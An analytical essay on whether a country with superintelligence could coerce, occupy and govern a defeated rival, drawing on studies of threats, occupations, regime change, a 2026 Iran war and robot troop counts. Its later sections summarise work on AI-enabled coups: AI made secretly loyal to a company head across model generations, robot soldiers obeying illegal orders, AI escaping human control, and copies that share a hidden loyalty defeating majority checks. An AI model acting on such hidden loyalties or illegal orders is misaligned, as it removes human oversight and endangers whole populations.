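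The treaty describes continuing rule over other countries in more detail than most of the plans for an American victory do. Two governments would decide what AI research people in India, France or Brazil could do, inspect them and punish those who disobeyed, with no fixed end date. The council could admit other powerful countries later. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses, and propose putting pressure on the rest. They acknowledge that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarianism, could expose sensitive information and would require the United States to give up its lead. They think racing is worse, but admit that governments don't currently have the political will to sign.

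### What soldiers expect after the first battle

Two military essays from 2026 consider what follows the first attacks. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026, Marine Corps University Press) opens with a war in 2030 between an American and a Chinese AGI. Neither system is allowed to harm people directly, so they destroy each other and almost all advanced technology within hours. Humanity returns to seventeenth-century conditions, and neither side knows who won. The story illustrates, rather than forecasts, an outcome that most plans for victory leave out, in which both countries are too damaged to impose terms on anyone.

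In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Marine Corps War College professor James Lacey expects a war of millions of drones moving too fast for people to direct. Any military that paused for human approval would lose. Commanders would therefore write instructions before the war, probably tens of thousands of pages, for AI to carry out. But Lacey doesn't think winning the drone battle would settle the war. The loser might refuse to accept defeat, or both sides might run out of drones and missiles first. In either case, soldiers would have to go in on the ground, because a country can't hold and protect land from the air.

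Lacey thus disagrees with the idea that overmatch brings control, but he says nothing about how the soldiers would govern once they arrived. Surrender would also be harder in the kind of war he describes, because an AI following orders that nobody can revise in time might go on attacking a government that was trying to give in. The commander's instructions would have to specify who could offer a surrender, how the AI should recognise a genuine one and what it should leave standing so that somebody could still carry out the terms. Lacey wants officers to write moral limits into the order, but he doesn't mention terms for ending the war.

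## What does the record of threats, occupations and imposed governments predict?

Political scientists have counted how often strong countries got what they wanted from weaker ones, and most of the results would discourage a future winner. Threats by the militarily stronger side fail more often than they succeed, more than half of modern occupations failed, and leaders installed by foreigners are often removed by force. But some conquerors profited from their victims for years, and Germany and Japan became lasting allies of the United States after it defeated them.

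### Why strong states' threats fail

The political scientist Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. He counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met the main substance of the demand. Taking what was demanded by force did not count, so he classed the American threat before the 1991 Gulf War as a failure even though the coalition freed Kuwait. By this standard, 87 threats (41 per cent) succeeded.

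| Type of threat | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or displayed force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger made no display | 48 | 13% |

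Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, objects that these findings would mean military weakness helps states coerce others, which contradicts 2,000 years of thinking about war. Sechser offers the findings only as simple correlations, and he cites a more sophisticated study in which states with nuclear superiority tended to win crises. The figures also depend on which threats governments choose to make. A strong state can often get small concessions without making a threat, so those successes are not counted. A weak state seldom risks a threat unless it has a special reason to expect success.

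Sechser also leaves out threats between countries already at war, the kind a victor would make. Whether a threat counts as a success also depends on how much the target has to concede. Matthew Cebul cites a study of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete success, whereas Sechser counts American threats against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s among his successes.

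Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains how strength could lead to failure. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1. The stronger country, the challenger, would win a war over it with probability 0.5 and would suffer losses worth 0.2 from fighting. It doesn't know whether its target is tough, with losses of 0.1 from fighting, or weak, with losses of 0.2. A target will concede up to the challenger's chance of winning plus the target's own losses, which is 0.6 for a tough target and 0.7 for a weak one. The challenger can safely demand 0.6, or it can gamble on 0.7 and fight if the target refuses. Gambling is the better choice when the chance of facing a tough target is below (w − t)/(c + w), where w, t and c are the losses from fighting for a weak target, a tough target and the challenger. In this example, that threshold is 25 per cent.

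Now suppose the challenger grows stronger. It would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting would reduce its own payoff by only 0.1, a tough target's by 0.15 and a weak target's by 0.3. Its safe demand rises to 0.75 and its risky one to 0.9, and the risky demand is now the better choice as long as the chance of a tough target is below 37.5 per cent. The stronger challenger gets more when the target gives in, but it also runs a greater risk of refusal, because it demands more and has less to fear from war.

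Sechser then adds a possible second dispute, which gives even a weak target a reason to refuse, because giving in would reveal its weakness and lead the challenger to demand more next time. If the second dispute matters 0.6 times as much as the first, the most that a weak target will concede falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Faced with a larger demand, it would rather fight once and have the challenger mistake it for a tough target. In 1939 Soviet negotiators repeatedly pointed to an island on a map and asked whether the Finns might give it up, hoping to discover their limit, but the Finns refused to reveal it. Stalin got more land by war than he had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 of his soldiers died.

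A challenger could compensate for this fear by demanding less or paying the target. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that strong states tend to compensate too little because they underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* recommends that powerful states cultivate a reputation for restraint so that others believe their promises. Its evidence comes from a survey in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. The survey shows how members of the public reason, but a government under threat may behave differently.

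### When occupations work

Occupiers don't have to rely on threats from a distance, but their record is not much better. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 completed occupations since 1815 and judged seven successes, four mixed and thirteen failures. To count as a success, an occupation had to protect the occupier's interests long after the troops left and achieve enough to justify its cost. He admits that these judgements are subjective, but thinks changing a few would not affect his conclusions.

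In his account, occupiers need years to build a government that won't threaten them, but the longer they stay, the more the population resents them and the more their own voters want to leave. Three conditions can give them more time: the population believes it needs help, usually because war has wrecked the country; both sides fear the same enemy; and the occupier can convince people that it will leave and hand power to a government of their own. Five of the seven occupations in which people saw a need for help succeeded, while eleven of the thirteen in which they saw none failed.

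Japan met all three conditions. The American occupation began with 450,000 troops and lasted almost seven years. The war had ruined the country, and keeping the emperor as a symbol reduced opposition. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru was sceptical of many American reforms but wrote that Japan owed General Douglas MacArthur gratitude for keeping Soviet troops out of the northern island of Hokkaido. Stalin may already have given up on Japan by then, but fear of the Soviets was enough to make the Americans more welcome. In West Germany, the American official John McCloy found that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet danger was closest, but met more criticism elsewhere.

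The Soviet threat also led the United States to reverse its early policy of limiting German and Japanese industry, because it now needed strong allies. Both countries already had modern economies and skilled officials, so they could pay for much of their own recovery. Japan paid twice as much in occupation costs as it received in American aid. Korea had suffered much less war damage, and its people wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule. The Americans there had far more trouble winning support during the same period.

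Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, so it is hard to tell which condition mattered most. The seventh is the allied occupation of France after Napoleon. Ambitious occupations that rebuilt a country's politics and economy also did better than limited ones that only tried to keep it harmless. Nine of the seventeen ambitious occupations were at least partly successful, compared with two of the seven limited ones. This suggests that even a modest aim, such as a ban on one technology, may not be easy to enforce. But the difference may only mean that occupiers attempted more in places that mattered to them and had a good chance of recovery.

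### What a ruthless conqueror can get

Edelstein's sample leaves out conquerors who meant to stay. He excludes German rule in wartime France for that reason, and Soviet control of eastern Europe because it had no clear end before 1989. The political scientist Peter Liberman used both cases in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) to argue that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit from ruling a modern industrial society. He also studied Belgium in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in 1923, and Japan's empire in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria.

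Liberman argues that modernity mostly makes a society easier for a conqueror to exploit, contrary to the common belief that modern economies are too complex and modern peoples too nationalistic. A rich society produces far more than its people need to survive, so there is more to take. Its railways, banks, telephone networks and police are centralised, and whoever controls them can watch and punish large numbers of people with few resources. Most people have jobs and families to lose, so they may keep working even if they hate the occupier, and few will resist unless they think many others will too.

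Germany governed occupied France largely through French ministries, police and railways, and in some years it took more than a third of French output. In the Ruhr, miners and officials at first refused to cooperate, with support from the German government. The government could not afford to pay them for long and called off the resistance within nine months. The mine owners then agreed to deliver coal. Soviet troops crushed uprisings in East Germany, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and governments loyal to Moscow lasted for about four decades.

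This is the best historical evidence that overmatch can produce obedience, and it weakens any claim that nationalism always defeats a conqueror. But what worked for coal may not work for a ban on AI research. A conqueror can count the coal and punish a mine that delivers too little, but would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory has stopped its work or is hiding it. German rule in France also lasted only four years, and resistance grew as Germany began to conscript French workers. Moscow eventually had to subsidise some of the countries it controlled. Such methods would also breach the limits that Dario Amodei wants democracies to accept, and would give every unconquered country a reason to join the other side.

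### Leaders with two masters

Installing a friendly government has a poor record, though it seems to take less effort than occupation because local people do the governing. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, compiled the cases of foreign-imposed regime change from the past two centuries, including 120 leaders whom foreign powers removed between 1816 and 2011. He found that regime change made civil war more likely, made later leaders more likely to lose office violently, and did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening country and its target. The last finding is the most damaging to the case for regime change, since a government usually installs a new leader abroad to stop having trouble with that country.

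Downes attributes the failures partly to the new leader's need to satisfy both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs. If he carries out the foreign power's policy, his citizens may rebel, but if he does what they want, he may end up in the same quarrel with the foreign power as the man he replaced. Removing a government can also scatter its army, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

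How an imposed government fares depends largely on what the foreign power changes. A book note from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes Downes's three categories of regime change as removing only the leader, removing the leader and building new institutions, and restoring an earlier regime. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that swapping one leader for another is the most common type and the most likely to fail. In the chapter *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, Downes argues that leaders installed this way are especially likely to be removed by force because they arrive without institutions to support them.

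Countries that attract intervention are often unstable already, and some would have had a civil war anyway. Downes tries to allow for this by comparing countries that were similar beforehand, though no comparison can capture everything that made a foreign government decide to act. The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* points out that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards, so the record contains few cases like Germany and Japan. A critic writing for ISSF, a review forum for security scholars, adds that a data set limited to forcible removals leaves out foreign interventions that helped settle civil wars, including some that led to stable democracies.

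China is neither weak nor poor. If a foreign power somehow replaced its government, its wealth and experienced civil service would make it more like Germany in 1945 than Afghanistan in 2001. But Germany had surrendered unconditionally after years of destruction, and many of its people feared the Soviet Union more than the Western occupiers.

### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while the United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. According to Newsweek, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Al-Shalchi (2026) reports in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* that the attacks killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and dozens of other leaders on the first day. In five weeks, the attacks destroyed Iran's small air force,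 its air defences and nearly all of its navy apart from speedboats.

The attackers hoped that Iranians would overthrow their government. The day before the war, Foreign Affairs' *What It Will Take to Change the Regime in Iran* (2026) recommended striking hard and leaving the rest to the population, since the Islamic Republic was perhaps at its weakest since 1979 and had just faced its largest uprising. President Trump told Iranians to "take over your government. It will be yours to take" (quoted in Jackson, *An Unlearned Lesson*, 2026).

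No uprising overthrew the government. Iran's constitution provided for a temporary council to take over the supreme leader's duties, and on 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Masoud Pezeshkian remained president. Iranian units had prepared to fight without central direction and attacked American bases and allies across the region. Above all, Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's traded oil passes, causing a global fuel crisis.

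American demands then shifted from a new government to nuclear limits and an open strait. After a ceasefire on 8 April and failed talks in Pakistan, the United States blockaded Iran in turn. In mid-June Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a draft under which Iran would stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years, dismantle its nuclear facilities and admit inspectors. The memorandum the two governments signed on 17 June was less demanding, at least in its published terms. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely. The two sides had yet to agree how to deal with the uranium. AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* adds that the deal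 envisaged a $300 billion reconstruction fund.

Iran had made a nuclear concession, received large benefits in return, and kept its government. The deal lasted three weeks. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported that the two sides exchanged attacks in late June and then agreed to stop. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships.

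Washington then tried to isolate Iran. In August, Ynetnews' *Iran is ‘bleeding badly’* (2026) reported that Trump was holding off on further escalation and betting that sanctions and a naval blockade would make Tehran compromise, while Iran was still demanding major concessions. The energy secretary told ABC News that the president was "playing the long game" (*Trump signals economic pressure in Iran conflict as talks stall*, 2026).

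By early December neither side had given in. Mojtaba Khamenei was still supreme leader, the campaign of economic isolation continued and the crisis in the strait was unresolved. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen had begun an offensive in September and attacked Saudi airports in October. On 7 December Aljabiri (2026) was still asking, in *America's war of attrition against Iran*, whether Washington could turn its military and financial advantages into a political result. His outlet, the Euro Times, also reported that Iran was still earning money from refined oil products despite the blockade. The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November. The Republicans lost control of Congress that month, partly because of the war.

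### Judgements of the war

*How to Raise the Odds of Regime Change in Iran* (Pollack, 2026) called the military campaign against Iran "jaw-droppingly competent" in March but described Trump's decision to attack as a high-stakes gamble. Five months later, Barbara Leaf, a former American diplomat, said the attackers had ended up with a "hardened and very radical regime" (quoted in Krauss, 2026, *Six months on, the Iran war has changed the Middle East*). *Islamic Republic 3.0* (Stephen N R) similarly describes a more militarised state in which the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, has gained power.

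The war may even have helped the government survive. Another essay in Foreign Affairs points out that in 2025 the currency had lost half its value, inflation was close to 50 per cent and hundreds of thousands of people had protested. It argues that, without the war, the Islamic Republic would have had to change its ideology to survive. Nobody can test that, and the government had just crushed the protests with extreme violence. The Washington Examiner's *Why regime change did not happen in Iran* (2026) blames poor preparation, arguing that foreign encouragement can bring people into the open before they are organised enough to protect themselves from the secret police.

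The results so far fit Schelling's distinction closely. The attackers could destroy aircraft and kill leaders without anyone's cooperation, but they needed somebody inside Iran to surrender the uranium, leave the ships alone and form a new government. On those demands they have obtained one short-lived agreement. Supporters of the pressure campaign can reply that it is too early to judge. Iran has lost most of its conventional forces, and Al-Monitor's *Can Trump's economic war ultimately force Iran to compromise?* (2026) described its ability to absorb another major shock as shrinking. Isolation might still produce a better deal than the one in June.

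Iran also had little reason to trust American promises. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement and had attacked Iran during negotiations. A government that expects another attack whatever it signs has a strong reason to keep its uranium and its hold on the strait.

### Would superintelligence change the pattern?

No winner in these studies had anything like the capabilities that the AI scenarios describe, and Sechser's model suggests that a complete advantage could work better than a large one. Suppose the challenger would win with probability 0.95 and war would cost even a tough target 0.15 of what is at stake. Fighting would then be worth 1 − 0.95 − 0.15 = −0.1 to the target, so it would do better to hand over everything. A weak target would gain nothing by pretending to be tough, because a tough one would give in too. The poor record of moderately stronger states therefore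 doesn't show that a country with superintelligence would meet the same resistance.

The argument has two limits. First, the target has to believe in the advantage, which is hard when it comes from a new weapon that nobody has seen in use. Sechser's figures suggest that displays of force help, but displaying a superintelligent cyberweapon might also show the target how to defend itself. Second, the model, like Fearon's, assumes that the winner of a war gets everything it demanded. That is reasonable when the demand is for an island. But the United States could be almost certain of winning an air war against Iran and still have a poor chance of getting a friendly government out of it, and the second probability matters more for a demand to change the government.

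Superintelligence could raise that second probability too, for example by finding every hidden laboratory or by working out exactly how much a government would concede. It would do less to ease the loser's fear of further demands, and it might remove the condition that helped most in Germany and Japan, a Soviet threat that the occupier could protect them from. If one country had overpowered every rival, the losers would have nobody to fear more than the winner.

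### A deal, a siege or a coup

Of the three outcomes the AI texts propose, an accepted deal has the most support in the record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's offer to China leaves its government in place and includes payments, which should both make acceptance more likely. Sechser's model suggests that the United States should also ask for less than its strength seems to allow, since it can't be sure how much China would concede. Iran's memorandum shows that even a generous offer can collapse within weeks if the sides leave the main issue for later talks. Edelstein's conditions point to a further difficulty, since American troops could promise to leave Japan but a ban on Chinese superintelligence would have no end date. A shared fear of uncontrolled AI could replace the Soviet threat, but governments would have to feel it as strongly as the Germans and Japanese feared Soviet troops.

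Isolating a country until it surrenders, which is close to what Amodei proposed in 2024, has worked badly against Iran. China has a far larger economy than Iran, nuclear weapons and its own means of retaliation, such as its dominance in refining the rare earth metals that many electronics and weapons need. *Contra Schelling* argues more generally that economic ties between countries now make coercion by a dominant power less effective. The best reply is that a country may learn to live without trade in goods such as oil, but would fall further behind every year if it were cut off from rapidly improving AI. Holding out would therefore do China more harm, unless it could build or copy the technology itself. Even so, its leaders might prefer a poorer country to losing power, as Iran's have so far.

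A coup organised from outside is the riskiest of the three on Downes's evidence, at least if it only replaces the leaders. The coup in AI 2027 is followed by elections, so it belongs with the more promising cases in which the foreign power also changes the institutions. China's wealth and administration would also help. But an elected Chinese leader would still have to satisfy both Chinese voters and Washington.

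An engineered coup can also look successful for a long time. In 1953 the United States and Britain backed the overthrow of Iran's elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had nationalised the oil industry. The Shah then ruled as an American ally for a quarter of a century. Resentment of his rule led to the 1979 revolution, which brought to power the government that the United States was still trying to defeat in December 2026.

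## Could AI do the work of soldiers, police and administrators in a conquered country?

Past rulers needed large numbers of people to watch, punish and administer a conquered population, and those people could refuse. Germany governed occupied France largely through French policemen and officials, and the attackers of Iran in 2026 counted on an uprising that did not happen. Advanced AI might remove this dependence. Machines could do the work of an occupation, gather the information that informers used to provide, and carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. If they did, the poor record of past occupations would be weak evidence of what a country with superintelligence could achieve.

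Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued in a June 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that AI would be overwhelmingly strong at stopping local violence by individuals. Patel had raised Vietnam and Afghanistan, the same examples he put to Leopold Aschenbrenner a year later. Shulman replied that the Americans had been able to destroy any fixed position but couldn't easily stop local violence under the ethical, legal and reputational limits they accepted. The world already has enough cameras and microphones, many of them in smartphones, to monitor everyone alive, and AI could do the watching and listening. In his most extreme scenario, which borrows from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, people carry a device that can kill them by remote control, so any rebellion could be stopped as soon as it began.

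Shulman was describing an AI that had escaped human control, though he added that human authorities could misuse the same methods. His argument assumes the government has already surrendered and the AI dominates the territory from the air, so it doesn't cover how a winner would get a nuclear-armed government to surrender.

### How many soldiers would it take?

The best-known estimate of the labour an occupation needs comes from the RAND analyst James Quinlivan. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that the number of troops needed to keep order depends on the size of the population, not on the number of guerrillas. Most of the troops guard towns, check identities and cut off supplies to the rebels, so a country with twice as many people needs roughly twice as many troops.

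Quinlivan collected examples of the ratio of security forces to population, counting soldiers and police together. American police forces have about 2.3 officers per 1,000 people. The constabulary that patrolled the American zone of Germany after the Second World War had 2.2. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States used 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The highest ratios, about 20 per 1,000, were in the British campaigns in Malaya in the early 1950s and in Northern Ireland. Other writers treated 20 per 1,000 as a rule, and by 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps manual on counterinsurgency gave it as the minimum.

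The examples are a weak basis for a rule. Quinlivan called them "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that they did not all end in success. The ratio also depends on whom one counts. In Malaya he included about 40,000 regular troops and 71,000 police and constables for a population of 5.5 million, or about 20 per 1,000. The regular troops alone come to about 7 per 1,000. Adding the 210,000 part-time Home Guard members, not all of them armed, to his total would raise it to 58 per 1,000.

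Later researchers disagreed about whether 20 was too high or too low. *Boots on the Ground* (McGrath, 2006), a US Army study of mostly successful operations, found an average of 10.76 soldiers per 1,000, or 13.26 counting usable local forces. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Pentagon of 41 campaigns against insurgents, estimated that 16 troops per 1,000 gave an even chance of success and 40 gave a 75 per cent chance. It used only the population of the area where fighting took place, and counted a campaign as successful if the insurgents had not won militarily, even if neither side had. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), analysts at the Center for Army Analysis put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, rising with the level of violence. Kneece and colleagues had taken their cases from a database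 compiled by the same centre.

At 20 per 1,000, China's 1.4 billion people would require a force of 28 million. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops. Human troops also have to rotate, so if a third of the army could serve in China at any time, it would need 84 million members. Quinlivan concluded that some countries are too populous for outsiders to stabilise. With human troops, China is clearly one of them.

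### How many robots?

AI 2027 projects that a million robots will be produced each month. At one robot per soldier, replacing 28 million soldiers would take 28 months of total output. That is a long time to hold a country with too few forces, but a determined government could still complete a task that would be impossible without robots.

One robot might do the work of several soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) assumes that an AI can work about five times as many hours as a person. If that held for a robot on patrol, the winner would need 5.6 million robots, which would take less than six months to build. Recharging and repairs would raise that number, while cameras and drones could lower it by covering many posts without a robot on the ground.

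But the occupation would have to share the robots with factories, mines, farms and the winner's own armed forces. If the occupation received a tenth of output and each robot replaced one soldier, assembling the force would take 280 months, or more than 23 years. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates.

| Force per 1,000 people | Force needed for China | Months if one robot replaces one soldier | Months if one robot replaces five | Months if one replaces one, with a tenth of output | Months if one replaces five, with a tenth of output |
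|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (American constabulary in Germany) | 3.1 million | 3 | under 1 | 31 | 6 |
| 10.76 (McGrath's average) | 15.1 million | 15 | 3 | 151 | 30 |
| 20 (the usual rule) | 28 million | 28 | 6 | 280 | 56 |
| 40 (75 per cent chance for Kneece and colleagues) | 56 million | 56 | 11 | 560 | 112 |

The answers run from less than a month to more than 46 years, so Quinlivan's ratio alone cannot settle the matter. The lowest row, based on the constabulary in Germany, is the least suitable for a country still resisting. The constabulary took over after a total defeat, when a much larger army had already occupied the American zone, and its duties were limited to public order and the black market.

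Growth in production would matter more than most of these assumptions. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, the full 28 million would take about 17 months. With a tenth of output, the wait would fall from 23 years to about four. A winner in the middle of an industrial explosion could therefore supply the labour fairly soon, though perhaps not in the first weeks. Quinlivan thought an intervening force had to establish visible order in the capital quickly or lose its credibility, and in Baghdad in 2003 looting began within days.

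Money might not be much of an obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. Running 28 million robots around the clock would cost about $4.4 trillion a year at $18 an hour and $245 billion at $1. The United States spent about $800 billion on its entire later war in Iraq.

Quinlivan's ratio leaves out the clerks, judges and engineers that an occupation also needs. Software could do much of their desk work without waiting for factories to build machines, so administration may be easier to automate than patrols. But a court or tax office run by foreign software would still need people to bring disputes to it and report their income.

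### Informers and cameras

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explained why armies with ample firepower often fail to control civilians. Violence makes people obey only if obeying keeps them safe. An army that doesn't know who is helping the enemy will punish the innocent along with the guilty, and some of the innocent may decide they would be safer with the rebels. The neighbours usually know who is involved, but they keep quiet unless the army can protect them from revenge. Soldiers therefore have to control a village before its people will talk. Kalyvas tested this theory with evidence from the Argolid, a region of Greece, during the German occupation and the accompanying civil conflict. He found that selective killing was most common where one side was dominant but lacked complete control. He also argued that many informers were pursuing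 private quarrels.

AI could do a lot to solve this problem. Rebels can threaten a human informant's family, and an informant may accuse a neighbor because of a grudge. Cameras avoid both risks. A system that combined phone locations, purchases and conversations might identify a rebel courier without help from anyone who knew him.

Studies suggest that governments can already use digital surveillance to find and suppress opponents. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that after Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems, local governments arrested more political activists, spent more on security and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to win over everyone else with public goods. Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more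 facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Anita Gohdes's *Repression Technology* (2020) found that the Syrian government's killings were more targeted where people had better internet access, which gave the regime more to monitor.

All three studies concern governments watching their own populations. Chinese officials already controlled the identity registers, police stations, courts and telephone companies, and they spoke the language. A foreign ruler would have to seize those systems intact or build new ones. Retreating officials could erase the databases, and residents could leave their phones at home. Kalyvas's point about control would still apply, because somebody has to keep the cameras powered and connected, and somebody has to arrest the people they identify.

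In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They argued that governments began losing more of these wars after the First World War because their armies mechanised, and soldiers in vehicles spent less time among civilians and learned less about who was who. Their finding may not carry over to AI, because a machine that spoke the local dialect and remembered every household might learn more than a foot patrol. But an occupier that kept its robots in armoured compounds to protect them would have the same problem as the mechanised armies.

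Accuracy is also a problem, because in a large population even a small error rate produces millions of false accusations. Suppose that one Chinese citizen in 1,000, or 1.4 million people, actively resists. A system that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1.4 million resisters and 14 million innocent people, so about 91 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Punishing them all would be the indiscriminate violence that Kalyvas thought drove people to the rebels. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, the innocent share would fall to about 9 per cent. Superintelligence might manage that, but the winner would have trouble checking, because it would have no independent list of resisters.

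### Obedient crowds and honest engineers

Finding opponents is easier than getting good work and truthful reports from everyone else. A camera that shows an engineer at her desk can't easily show that she has noticed a fault in a turbine and decided not to mention it.

AI could help here too, by estimating what an honestly run factory should produce and investigating when actual output differs. This would work best for routine output, where there are many similar factories to compare. A winner that only wanted to ban superintelligence would need less from the population than one that wanted a flourishing economy, because it would only have to keep researchers from working on superintelligence, not make them productive. But researchers can exchange ideas in conversation and on paper, so a thorough ban could require the winner to monitor private life as well as data centres.

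In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compared neighbouring counties and found that those with more informers had less trust, lower incomes and more unemployment after German reunification. People who suspect that any colleague may be reporting on them share less and take fewer risks. Machine surveillance might do less damage to trust between neighbours, because nobody would need to wonder which neighbour was informing, but it could make people just as cautious.

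A winner whose robots did all the work could ignore these losses and would only need the population to stay quiet. The case for machine rule is most convincing in this situation, but the population would also be in the most danger. Patel observed to Shulman that colonisers usually had a reason not to kill everyone, because much of a territory's value lay in its people. If machines produced the wealth, a conqueror would lose that reason. Forethought compares the effect on a country's own citizens to that of oil money, which lets some governments neglect the taxpayers they no longer depend on.

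### Soldiers who never refuse

The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but the government still fell. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces assembled there did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened within weeks. Better information would not have saved the government without people willing to act on it.

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can disobey, leak, strike or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought argues that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him, and later replace the allies who helped him to power. This might happen without any announced plan for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without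 settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

Forethought describes two other routes. The head of an AI company could order his systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass on that loyalty until it reached the army's robots. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, hack the army's machines or plan a political takeover. Neither route requires the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening.

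Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect authoritarian states to push hard for autonomous weapons because their populations are ageing, they fear the United States, and machines would make them less dependent on soldiers who might turn on them. Aschenbrenner's picture of a dictator with robot police also assumes that machines would make a ruler less dependent on people who might turn on him.

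### Rule without an end date

Loyal machines might also keep a ruler in power for far longer than human followers could. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. The paper only briefly discusses whether anyone would want to build them.

The institution would first store its goals in AI minds that could judge new situations, and keep copies in many places. It would correct errors in the copies with the methods computers already use for data. In a hard case, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no chance to drift, and ask it for a ruling. Other AIs would test the systems doing the daily work, reset them often and compare the answers of several copies.

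*AGI and Lock-in* then lists reasons why governments have fallen in the past: foreign armies overthrew them, rulers aged and died, new technology changed people's values, and populations rebelled. Old age may matter less than one would expect, since an analysis the paper cites suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, which AI forces would not do. Others succeed against loyal forces, but a government with a large enough advantage in power would prevent that too.

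The surveillance in this scheme could be fairly limited, because the dominant institution would only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength or settling space on their own. This partly answers Barnett and Scher's open question of how little a winner could interfere in other countries and still keep its position. People could run their own schools and cities, at least if the institution could recognise a dangerous project without watching everything else.

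The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the machines will do what their owners want. The paper acknowledges that people currently know less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control one another. Enough time and effort would probably solve this, according to the paper, but a country racing to victory might not have the time.

Comparing copies also works only if they fail independently. If each AI had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and their failures were unrelated, a majority of five would go wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If all five came from the same company and shared a hidden loyalty, the majority would be no safer than a single copy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this danger in an army where one project's AI designs most of the systems, so one flaw compromises most of them.

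### From one's own capital to someone else's

Most of these arguments concern a ruler's own country or an institution that already dominates the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* mentions foreign conquest only briefly, saying that the leaders of a coup in the most advanced country might eventually control the rest of the world. *AGI and Lock-in* begins either with most of the world's powers agreeing to create the institution or with an institution that nobody can challenge. Neither explains how a foreign power would set up its rule in a country it had just defeated.

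A president who seizes power at home has advantages that a conqueror lacks. He already holds a legal office, the army's machines are in place, and many officials will obey him out of habit or because they aren't sure he has broken the law. A conqueror first has to disarm or take control of the other army, then transport its own machines, supply them with electricity and parts, and connect them to networks that the enemy built. It also needs the registers that show who lives where, and it has to remove or take over the old government's AI systems, some of which may contain traps. Meanwhile, other countries will be deciding whether to help the resistance.

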